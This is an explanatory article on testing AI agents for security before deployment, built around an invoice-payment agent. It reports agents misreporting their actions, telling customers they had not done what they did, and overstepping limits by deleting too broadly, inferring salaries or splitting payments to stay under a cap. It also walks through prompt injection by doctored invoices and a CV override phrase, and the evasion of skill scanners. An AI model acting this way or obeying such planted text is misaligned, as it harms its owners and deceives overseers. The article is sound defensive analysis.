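# Can security testing before deployment assess AI agents whose behaviour is decided at runtime?

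## What is being tested when an AI agent is tested before use?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A chatbot replies with text, but an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or send money, then use the result to choose its next action. Organisations use agents for work such as coding, banking and commerce, and have good reason to test them before connecting them to live accounts. A security test is meant to show whether an agent could leak data, damage systems or pay the wrong people, including when someone tries to make it do so.

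In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry and researchers for advice on securing AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for taking "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" distinguishes agents from software such as a payroll program, whose developers decided beforehand what it would do in each case. NIST limited its questions to systems whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent itself, which excludes chatbots that only talk. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, replied that there is not yet a rigorous, settled definition of an agent, though its own working definition (systems that can determine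 what actions to take and then take them) is nearly the same as NIST's.

### An invoice agent and its four layers

A company might hand its supplier invoices to an agent. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, send email and make payments from the company's bank account. It can also look up each supplier's name, open orders and usual bank account in a ledger. Every morning a clerk starts the agent and tells it to pay any invoice that is due and matches an order.

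In its reply to NIST, Anthropic names four layers that determine what an agent can do. The bottom layer is the model, here a language model, which takes in text and produces more text one small piece (a "token") at a time. The invoice agent's model can only write a request to pay a certain sum to a certain account, and a tool must carry out the payment. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on something outside itself. This agent has one each for reading mail, looking up entries in the ledger, sending mail and making payments. How much a tool permits matters as much as whether the agent has it. Anthropic points out that an agent that needs to make payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay any recipient it chooses.

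The harness, which NIST's definition calls "scaffolding", sits between the model and the tools. It supplies the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls, carries results from one step to the next and keeps the model working until the task ends. The execution environment is the machine, network and accounts where the agent's actions take effect. For the invoice agent, that means a server, mailbox credentials, and a bank account with whatever limits the bank enforces.

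Anthropic argues that most security evaluation looks only at the model, while the harness and environment determine how much damage a failure does. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in directing attention away from them, but academic measurements support the general point. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside three harnesses on 128 simulated work tasks, each with an attacker's instruction planted in the material. For the model GLM-5.2, the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the attacker got what he wanted) was 54.7% in a harness called OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The ranking of models also changed with the harness. MiniMax M3 resisted attacks best of the six models tried in OpenClaw, but in Nanobot its attack success rate was about twice that of GLM-5.2.

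The effect is not always so large. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, put four models through 156 simulated retail-banking cases in five harnesses, with ordinary customers and no attacker. One model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly depending on the harness, while for another the harness made no detectable difference. Earlier studies that Huyut cites also disagree about the size of the effect, and one attributed only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety to the harness. It seems nobody can tell in advance whether a given model is sensitive to its harness, so Huyut reasonably concludes that a bank should validate the two together. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise treats evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and model working together. Tests of the invoice agent should ideally include the payment tool and the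 bank limits too, since resisting every planted instruction in a laboratory harness is rather weak evidence of how the model would behave with the company's own mailbox and bank account.

### Behaviour that does not exist yet

Suppose the company had bought a conventional invoice program instead. Its developer might have written code that pays the account on file if the order number matches an open order and the amounts agree, and otherwise puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. Both branches exist in the source code before release, so a reviewer can read them and a tester can run each one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes traditional software as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. This is slightly idealised, since programs that depend on timing can vary too, but even these follow branches that somebody wrote.

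The invoice agent also has code, in its harness, but that code only runs a loop. It sends the text so far to the model, runs whatever tool the model calls, adds the result to the text, and repeats. The code does not contain the decision to pay, which the model generates during the run. That decision depends on the task, the data the agent has read by then, and chance.

Of these, the dependence on data is the most difficult for a tester. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI search company Perplexity's reply to NIST, that plain text acts as code in an agent because it steers which tools the model calls. An agent's control flow (the order in which it does things) therefore depends on text that nobody has seen until the agent is running. For example, an email that arrives on Thursday is in effect part of the program that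 runs that day, but a reviewer checking the agent on Monday could not have read it.

An agent's behaviour can vary by chance because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it then draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating each set-up ten times on the same 500 tasks. Results varied even at temperature zero, which should remove chance. They point to rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences then grew into different strategies.

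When AI agents repeat a task, the values they pass to their tools tend to vary more than the choice and order of the tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had six models do each of 19 office-type tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The values they passed to those tools agreed less, at 0.69. The models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, now well behind the best, and most of the differences were harmless, such as a search phrased another way. In payments, however, a different value can be harmful. An agent can pay a thief instead of a supplier by using the same tools in the same order with a different account number.

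The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is the agent's trajectory. Here is a harmless one for the invoice agent:

1. The agent lists the unread mail and finds a message from a paper supplier with an invoice attached.
2. It opens the attachment, which gives an order number, a total of £4,200 and a bank account ending in 3310.
3. It looks the supplier up in the ledger and finds an open order for £4,200 and the same account.
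4. It calls the payment tool with that account, that amount and the invoice number.
5. The bank confirms the payment, and the agent emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way.

Nobody wrote this procedure down, so another time the agent might check the ledger before opening the attachment, or write to the supplier about a missing order number. Either would be fine.

Testers need the whole trajectory because an agent's closing message is an unreliable account of what it did. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database rather than by the agent's message. In 26% of rule violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer it had *not* taken the action it had just taken, so a reviewer reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

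### Where the harm comes from

The most discussed danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads while doing its task. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system may follow it.

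An AI agent can obey instructions hidden in the data it reads because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar weakness, which let an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and values separately, so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. A language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training it to give some parts of the text priority helps, but David C thinks there is a good chance that there will never be a fix as complete as the one for databases.

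In the harmful trajectory, the message again comes from the paper supplier's real address, but it was sent by someone who has broken into the supplier's mail system. This is ordinary fraud, and ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice*, written for chartered accountants, warns of invoices sent from a genuine supplier's hacked systems. The order number and amount are right, but the attachment gives an account ending in 8872. A line of small, pale type adds that the supplier has changed banks and that automated systems should treat older records as out of date. The agent opens the attachment, looks up the ledger, sees that the accounts differ, and finds an explanation in the attachment. It calls the payment tool with the account ending in 8872, the harness runs as designed, and the bank carries out a valid order. The agent then sends its polite email.

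*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes almost the same attack and adds that employees cannot be relied on to check invoice details at scale. A particular agent may not fall for it. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used doctored invoice fields to try to make a banking assistant pay an attacker, and none of the twelve runs in their main evaluation succeeded. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into such a result. It shows that the four automated attack services they used failed to carry out this attack under the test conditions, but not whether the assistant is secure.

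Harm can also come from a faulty or backdoored component, even when the mailbox contains no suspicious text. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a component to be triggered later. NIST's request covers backdoored models, and Li and colleagues extend the concern to suppliers of tools, memory services and add-on skills. Suppose an outside firm hosts the ledger lookup. If that service starts returning the wrong account number, whether because of an attack or a bug, the invoice agent will pay the wrong account while following its instructions correctly. Anthropic notes that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it. A tool installed locally stays at a version the customer can inspect, which considerably reduces this risk.

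Finally, an agent can take a harmful or unwanted route to a legitimate goal, within its permissions, even when no component is faulty and no attacker is present. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clear out last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all that fit either. Another agent, without access to email, passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third cannot open the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog might split a payment that exceeds its limit into two that do not.

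This kind of failure is hard to write a test for because the ability to find routes nobody spelled out also makes agents useful. Anthropic's engineering guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test problem about booking a flight. The model failed the test as written but got the user a better result. Whether such a route is resourceful or a breach depends on what the owner would have authorised, and a test can penalise it only if the designer thought of it or left room for someone to judge.

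### Inspecting, trying out and checking live

Evidence about an agent's security comes from static analysis, trial runs and runtime checks. Static analysis means examining the agent's code, prompts, tool descriptions and permissions without running it. An analyst could find that the invoice agent's payment tool accepts any account number and that the agent reads mail from strangers, but cannot tell which account number the model will write when the agent runs.

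In a trial run, testers give the agent test tasks before deployment and record what it does. They might connect the invoice agent to a copy of the mailbox and a pretend bank. Bai and colleagues similarly confined every payment and message in their study to mock services. Anthropic's guide recommends several attempts at each task, since the agent may pass once and fail the next time. An attack test, often called red teaming, is a trial run in which the tester also plays the attacker, for instance by planting the doctored invoice.

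A runtime check examines a proposed action during real operation, before the action takes effect. For the invoice agent, it could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the payee's account with the ledger and block the payment if they differ. Li and colleagues recommend such checks because the code blocks a prohibited action whatever the model produces. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise places permission gates where an agent moves from planning to acting. Developers can test the checking code in advance, but the code can check Thursday's payment only when the agent proposes it.

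Trial runs before deployment are dynamic tests, because the agent is running, with its model generating tokens and its tools returning results. People often cause confusion by calling all testing before deployment "static testing". The field also uses "static" in another sense. When Li and colleagues criticise "static test suites", they mean fixed lists of attacks that never adapt to the defence, and testers still have to run the agent to use those lists.

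The objection that advance testing cannot see behaviour decided at runtime has force against static analysis, at least for the model's choices. In a trial run, the tester can observe those choices, but they are made with the test's invoices and that day's random draws rather than those the agent will meet in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents may show behaviours that are difficult to anticipate before deployment, and says that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life. Current practice supports this. Huo and colleagues cite a survey of open-source agent projects in which only about 7 to 8% of tests addressed security, performance, privacy or anything else beyond whether the agent does its job.

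## What can be learned by inspecting an agent without running it?

Static analysis can show whether anything would stop the invoice agent from paying the wrong account. This is often more useful than predicting the agent's payments, which static analysis cannot do. If the payment tool does not compare the account with the ledger, the company can add that check before the agent reads any email, however easily the model can be fooled.

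### What there is to read

An analyst starts by collecting whatever shapes the agent's behaviour and exists before it runs. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, an essay on applying programming-language research to agents, observe that an agent's program is spread over prompts, tools, memories and workflows, so the source code alone is not enough. For the invoice agent, the analyst would want:

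- the harness code
- the prompt, including the clerk's daily instruction
- the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the schemas that fix the form of each argument
- the code behind each tool, where the company has it (it does not have the code of a ledger lookup hosted by an outside firm)
- the permissions on the mailbox and the bank account
- any rules about the order of steps, of which this agent has none
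- any installed skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a procedure, often with scripts. People download skills from public hubs, and the agent follows the instructions using whatever access it already has. Someone might add a skill to the invoice agent to help it read foreign invoices.

Before tracing any data, an analyst can compare what a component can do with what it needs. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Maliciousness* for 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, mostly by having a language model read every file. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, meaning more or less any command on the user's machine, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The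 list also removes confirmation prompts and does not restrict what the skill can do.

None of this makes a skill malicious, since some skills, such as those for building software, need the shell. But an invoice-reading skill has no need for it, so the company could reject the skill or take the shell away from the agent without knowing the author's intentions.

### Tracing data from the mailbox to the bank

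Taint analysis is the main technique for finding dangerous combinations. The analyst picks sources, where data controlled by an outsider enters the program, and sinks, where the program does something consequential. A tool marks data from the sources as tainted, follows it through assignments, function calls and files, and reports any path by which it can reach a sink. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database command.

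In an agent, the path runs through a model, and the usual method fails there because there may be no copied string to follow. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes models rewriting or summarising untrusted text, or using it to choose a later tool. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that once outside text has reached the model, an outsider may influence every argument of every tool the model can call.

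For the invoice agent, the tracing goes like this:

1. Anyone who knows the address can send an attachment to the accounts mailbox, so attachments are a source.
2. The mail tool returns the attachment's text to the model.
3. The model can call the payment tool, so the account number it supplies counts as tainted.
4. The payment tool sends that number to the bank without comparing it with the ledger. The bank transfer is the sink.

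The finding would then read something like "attachment → mail tool → model → payee account → bank transfer, no check on path", with the file and line where the payment tool calls the bank. Outgoing email would probably produce another finding, since the agent can read suppliers' bank details in the ledger and send messages to anyone.

The finding shows where the company could intervene. The company could change the payment tool to accept a supplier's name and look up the account number in the ledger. The analyst could then confirm that no attachment can supply an account number, though a forged invoice might still influence which supplier gets paid and how much. Taking choices away from the model in this way also makes some stronger proofs possible. The finding doesn't include a doctored invoice, and it doesn't give a probability of loss, since the path exists whether the model resists nearly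 every attempt or none.

### How ACaM divides the work

Some dangerous paths cross several tools that each look harmless. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one tool that fetches news and another that syncs the user's preferences. The news tool keeps its access token in a shared settings store, and the syncing tool sends the whole store, including the token, to a preferences server. Neither tool's description mentions this, and a reviewer reading either one alone would probably approve it.

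ACaM, which the team built at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, finds such leaks by combining conventional program analysis with a language model. Program analysis first maps the agent's tools and the channels between them, such as files, shared variables and network calls. It labels each channel public, internal or secret, and the language model can raise a label but not lower it. Program analysis then traces the data through the channels. In the example, it finds that the news tool writes a secret into the shared store, raises the store's label to secret, and finds that the syncing tool sends the store's contents out.

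ACaM uses the language model for questions of meaning that program analysis cannot settle from the code's structure. For example, a check of the user's role and a check of the user's language look the same to an analyser, but only the role check is likely to control privileges. Similarly, the news tool has to send its token to the news service to log in, but the preferences server has no use for the token. The language model cannot overrule anything that program analysis has established. If neither can resolve a point, ACaM records it as "unknown" instead of "safe".

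Santra and colleagues tested this division on 24 agents that they had annotated by hand, ten of them real and 14 variants with planted leaks. ACaM scored 0.983 on F1 for identifying what each component could do. F1 penalises both misses and false reports and has a maximum of 1. Without the language model, ACaM scored 0.934, and the language model alone scored 0.814 with the best prompting found for each agent. For reconstructing the leaks step by step, ACaM scored 0.980. Two standard code analysers scored at most 0.342, because they do not account for a model choosing tools. Language models alone scored up to 0.903, but they tended to identify the start and end of a leak correctly and miss the steps between. The team designed the planted leaks itself, so these scores may overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, though the comparison between the parts seems sound.

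ACaM's results on 43 real agents that nobody had tampered with are perhaps more persuasive. It reported 123 critical paths, 107 leading to the execution of an attacker's code and 16 to exposed secrets. The team confirmed by hand that each path existed and wrote working exploits for ten. In two of these, the agent loads a file at startup that an attacker with access to the same machine could have altered, and the attacker's code runs before the model has made any decision. A better-behaved model would not prevent this, and a trial run with the original file would look normal.

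ACaM also reported 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection, about 39 per agent. This count is less reliable because the step that confirmed it used the same language model as the rest of ACaM. The larger problem is that almost any agent that reads outside text and can act on it will have such a path. Santra and colleagues accept that the exposure remains "open by construction". A developer can use the list of paths to see where checks might go, but can learn very little from it about whether an attack would succeed.

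The analysis covers Python source code but excludes code that an author has deliberately obscured, code that changes itself after deployment, and remote services. ACaM therefore could not inspect the hosted ledger lookup. Analysing an agent costs 77 cents and takes just under a minute on average, so it is practical to repeat the analysis after every change.

### What SkillFortify proves

ACaM looks for problems, so an empty report might only mean that it missed them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a program that instead aims to prove that a skill cannot use more access than its author has declared.

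SkillFortify considers eight resources, including files, the network, the shell and databases, and four levels of access to each: none, read, write and admin, in rising order. It reads the skill's instructions, code, configuration and metadata, and infers the level of access that the skill needs. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. The skill passes if, for every resource r,

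inferred access(r) ≤ declared access(r).

The theorem is that a skill that passes the check will never exceed its declared access in any run. SkillFortify rounds up when it infers a skill's access, so the skill never uses more than the inferred access, and it passes only if the inferred access is no higher than the declared access. For example, if an invoice-reading skill declares that it only reads files but contains a web address, SkillFortify infers network access and fails it.

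The check depends on the first step. The rules assign a high enough level to everything they recognise, but they may not recognise every way of reaching the network. Bhardwaj calls the catalogue of modelled behaviours "necessarily partial" and limits the guarantee to what it covers. A skill that assembles a web address while running, or downloads its harmful part after inspection, may escape detection. The check also needs a declaration to compare the skill against, and the marketplace figures suggest that declarations are rare.

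The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model does with the access it has. A payment skill, for example, must declare write access to the network. It would stay within that declaration even if it paid a thief instead of the supplier, because none of the eight resources distinguishes one bank account from another. Bhardwaj leaves the agent's behaviour during a run to a separate system, and SkillFortify's own mechanism for enforcing declared limits at runtime is so far only a design.

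On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Ordinary pattern matching found all 250 and the rule for tracking information flow added none, so the theorem does not explain this result. Twelve of the 20 misses were skills with deceptive names or names that clash with a company's internal ones, which an analyser cannot spot without a list of the genuine names. The lack of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, whereas real skills routinely use the shell and the network.

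### Malicious instructions in plain language

Companies have long screened software with signature scanners, which look for known byte patterns, malicious web addresses and the fingerprints of known bad files. These scanners are good at recognising components that are already catalogued. For example, they can quickly catch a known password stealer in a skill without anyone having to work out what the skill is for.

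But a skill can do harm with an ordinary sentence. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a file organiser with a rule to select files of a certain type and send them for review. The rule contains no suspicious command or web address, and in many offices it would be reasonable. Following it becomes theft when a matching file contains login details. A signature cannot capture this, because an attacker can word the instruction in endless ways and an honest author might use the same words. The same is true of the line about new bank details in the doctored invoice.

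*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this affects scanners. The team assembled 91 tasks using malicious skills and 50 using harmless ones. For 81 of the 91, they added an attack to a popular harmless skill. VirusTotal, which checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the 91. Two scanners using fixed rules flagged 26 and 31. Two that added a language model flagged 44 and 50, with three or four false alarms each among the 50 harmless skills. The team's own language-model reviewer, which assesses what a skill would cause an agent to do during an ordinary task, flagged 80 with two false alarms. The reviewer's prompt and the test attacks both drew on the team's study of likely attacks, so the reviewer may do less well against attacks designed by other people.

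The team then ran agents with the same skills. With a minimal harness, the attack succeeded in 17 of the 91 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75 for Kimi K2.6. Sonnet's figure rose to 33 in the Claude Code harness, although the model also refused more often there. Stronger models have appeared since. The scanners read the same files in every case, so inspecting a skill can reveal that it is malicious but not how a particular agent will respond to it.

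Lan and Xiao compared inspection and execution more directly, as ways of detecting malicious skills. Their system reads a skill, writes tasks likely to trigger anything suspicious, plants bait such as a fake login file, and runs an agent in an isolated environment. It then classifies the skill based on the record of that run. They compared the system with six scanners that do not run anything, using 100 OpenClaw skills, half malicious and half harmless.

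| Method | Malicious skills flagged (of 50) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, general rules | 0 | 1 |
| ClawScan | 1 | 3 |
| Semgrep, rules written for skills | 17 | 0 |
| Aguara | 32 | 7 |
| SkillScanner | 35 | 6 |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 49 | 45 |
| Running the skill | 44 | 4 |

Running the skill gave the best balance between detections and false alarms, with nine more detections and two fewer false alarms than the standard SkillScanner. The version of SkillScanner with a language model caught nearly all the malicious skills, but only because it flagged nearly every skill, including benign ones.

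The gap widened when Lan and Xiao rewrote 20 of the malicious skills to look more innocent. SkillScanner went from catching all 20 to catching none after one round of rewriting, and Aguara did the same after two, while running the skills still exposed 19 or 20. The comparison favoured the runtime audit, because in each round they kept the version that the static scanners found least suspicious, and nobody tried to fool the audit. The result is good evidence that an attacker who can consult a scanner can defeat it, but weak evidence about an attacker who expects the skill to be run and could make it wait a week or ignore files that look like bait. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) cautions that a harmless run in an isolated environment does not prove that a skill is harmless, because the harmful behaviour may need a particular input, credential or delay to trigger it.

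The two approaches overlap more than the table suggests. In one of Lan and Xiao's cases, the agent read a skill's script, noticed code for sending a login file to a remote server, and refused to run it. The audit correctly counted the skill as malicious, but the evidence came from reading the script. *The Devil Wears Markdown* reports that adding static evidence to the record of a run caught five more malicious skills than the run alone, with no additional false alarms.

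Inspection has also improved. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) tested six detectors on seven collections of skills. The best detector, which uses a coding agent to read every file and assess whether the access fits the skill's purpose, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Many of the remaining errors were misjudgements. Detectors flagged sensitive operations that a skill legitimately needed, and in some of the misses the detector had identified the attack but rated it minor.

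These error rates are still a problem for a public hub, where most skills are harmless. An earlier survey that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Even at a higher rate of one in 500, the best detector would catch about 19 of the 20 malicious skills among 10,000 but also flag around 630 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of its warnings would be false. Taking a vote among scanners would not easily solve this, because they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners on OpenClaw's public hub disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had checked. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) points out that even agreement is not conclusive, because scanners that look for similar things can miss the same malicious skills.

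### The case for inspecting more

Most of these scanners look for malice or faulty code. Barke and Murali want developers to also inspect the agent's design and ask whether it permits a bad run even when no component is malicious. Their example is an agent that issues refunds, for which they propose three checks.

A refund must have the right form, and its amount must be positive and no more than the order total. The order number must be traceable to something the agent has looked up. The agent should also be unable to issue a refund until it has established that the order exists and that the customer has returned the item. An analyser can check this last requirement by working through the states that the workflow allows and warning if any of them makes a refund possible too early.

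The invoice agent would do badly in this inspection. Its payment tool accepts an account number from any source, and the harness lets the model pay straight after opening an attachment, without consulting the ledger. The clerk's instruction also does not cover the case where the account on the invoice differs from the one on file, so even an honest model might reasonably guess wrong. An inspector could see all of these problems on Monday, and they can be fixed without studying the model.

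Barke and Murali offer an agenda and report no measurements, but ACaM's results support the idea that deployed agents contain many defects that inspection could have caught. Santra and colleagues argue that each defect developers remove before deployment is one fewer for runtime checks to handle. The main drawback is that somebody has to write down the permitted workflow, and a strict one removes some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive. This seems worthwhile for payments, but the permitted steps may be hard to specify in advance for an agent doing open-ended research.

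Barke and Murali do not think static checks are sufficient, and they pair them with monitoring during the run. An agent may revise its own memory, plans or instructions while it works, so the inspected files may be out of date within days. Even if the files stay the same, they do not show whether the model will accept a line of small type about a supplier's new bank. No analyser can settle every question of this kind for every possible program. ACaM's map of an agent includes the model only as a node with no source code, connected to every tool it can call.

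## Can any advance check decide what every agent will do?

No inspection tool, however good, will predict what every program does. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this for almost any question about a program's behaviour. His theorem is about all programs at once, while a company only needs to know about the agent it is going to connect to its bank account. Several recent papers nonetheless conclude from this theorem and related ones that nobody can verify advanced AI.

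### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single method can determine correctly and in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it. "Never pays an account outside the ledger" is one such property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), a proposal for governing agents, gives the example of an agent staying within its refund limit.

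Suppose every program has a number, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes. This function may be undefined for some inputs, because the program may run forever on them. Let P be any set of computable functions that includes at least one and leaves out at least one. Then no algorithm can, for every x, finish and correctly answer whether φₓ is in P.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the payment tool's code contains a comparison with the ledger. It also does not rule out answers for individual programs. Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

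### A payment that depends on another computation

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program could solve it, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code. The second program would then loop forever if the first predicted that it would stop, and stop if the first predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

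The same trick works for payments:

1. Suppose a checker can read any agent's code and always report correctly whether the agent will ever pay the account ending in 8872.
2. Take any program M and any input w.
3. Write an agent that first runs M on w, without access to any tools, and pays account 8872 only if M finishes.
4. This agent makes the payment if and only if M stops on w, so the checker's verdict on the agent also settles whether M stops.
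5. M and w could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No such checker can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this construction with an operation that harms humans in place of the payment.

Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody can certify that the program is safe until somebody proves the conjecture.

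### What a checker and a monitor can enforce

No checker can predict every forbidden action. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares what several security mechanisms can do. It uses "static analysis" for anything that accepts or rejects a program before use, in finite time, and then leaves accepted programs alone. This includes simulating the program for a limited period, so the paper's result covers trial runs as well as reading code.

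Static analysis can enforce exactly those policies for which an algorithm can decide whether any given program complies. It can enforce "stops within 100 steps", because a checker can simulate 100 steps on every input that the program could read in that time. It can't enforce "eventually stops", because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

An execution monitor runs alongside the program and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector, which the computer needs to start. No static checker can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor only has to detect the write when the program attempts it. A runtime check on the invoice agent's payments works the same way.

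A monitor can enforce a policy only if some procedure would eventually detect every violation. Hamlen and colleagues found that this condition, which earlier researchers had thought sufficient, is not enough, because the monitor must also be able to intervene in time and without breaking the policy itself. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with a resource, and the system irrevocably gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor will detect this only after the harm is done. Hamlen and colleagues therefore characterise the policies a monitor can enforce as those that meet the detection condition and that a tool could also enforce by rewriting the program before it runs.

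Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it cannot. For example, an administrator may want programs to behave as though a secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare what a program does with what it would have done without the file, which may be impossible in finite time. A rewriting tool can instead remove the file from every directory listing the program receives. This guarantees the policy without solving the undecidable problem of whether the program would have leaked anything.

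### The finite rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle's paper examines separately how far evidence can prove programs safe and how far it can prove them unsafe. In its model, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approvals and another for refusals, and must back every decision with finite evidence that a machine can check. For a refusal, the evidence could be the number of the step at which the program performs the forbidden action. Programs have unlimited time and memory, and the gatekeeper can search for evidence indefinitely.

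Pérez-Acle considers three rules and proves the following:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violator? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A single payment to a thief proves that an agent takes the forbidden action, but running the agent without a violation, for however long, doesn't prove that it never will. Evidence from the code can show that many programs are safe, but if it could do so for every safe program, it would also reveal every case in which M never stops.

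It is harder to check that an agent keeps secrets and answers every request. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that has ended looks the same as one that is slow to continue. An agent that has answered a thousand customers may fail to answer the next, and no amount of waiting proves that a customer will never get an answer.

Rice's theorem already implied that no advance check could sort every program correctly. Pérez-Acle takes the argument about forbidden actions from Alfonseca and colleagues, and adds the comparison between approvals and refusals and a general condition for when evidence can confirm that a program satisfies a rule. Roughly, a finite record of events must be enough to show that the program has satisfied the rule, whatever it does later. A requirement to call an audit function before writing anything can meet this condition, but a ban on an action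 cannot.

The paper also shows that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve a safe one of about the rulebook's own length. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Finding such evidence would make the program unsafe, so none can exist under a reliable rulebook. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm, but the rulebook can never approve it.

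Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes these questions decidable. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and see what it does. But any checker that is always right must take about that long on some programs. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong. A program with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and checking the worst such program takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

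Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program. These were random instructions for a toy machine, so the figures are not estimates for deployed agents.

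In security, an attacker may well do this on purpose. But the adversary in these proofs writes the program and knows the checker, whereas a thief who sends a doctored invoice controls only some of the text the agent reads. The proofs fit a coding agent that writes and runs programs more closely, since an attacker's text could influence what it writes.

### What the theorems leave open

Pérez-Acle suggests asking whether a real agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. The invoice agent, which has four tools, does not. If its harness stopped every run after 50 tool calls, the theorem for unlimited programs would not apply.

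Proofs about a single agent are also possible. If the payment tool takes account numbers only from the ledger, an engineer can prove that the agent never pays an account outside it, whatever the model writes. But limiting the question to one agent does not help much if that agent will run any code it receives. Alfonseca and colleagues fix the harmful program and vary only its input, and they prove that it is still impossible to decide for every input whether harm will follow.

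Finally, a checker can reject some safe programs. Ideally, a checker would never pass an unsafe program (soundness), never reject a safe one (completeness) and always give an answer (termination). For arbitrary programs and rules like the one about payments, no checker can do all three, but one can do any two.

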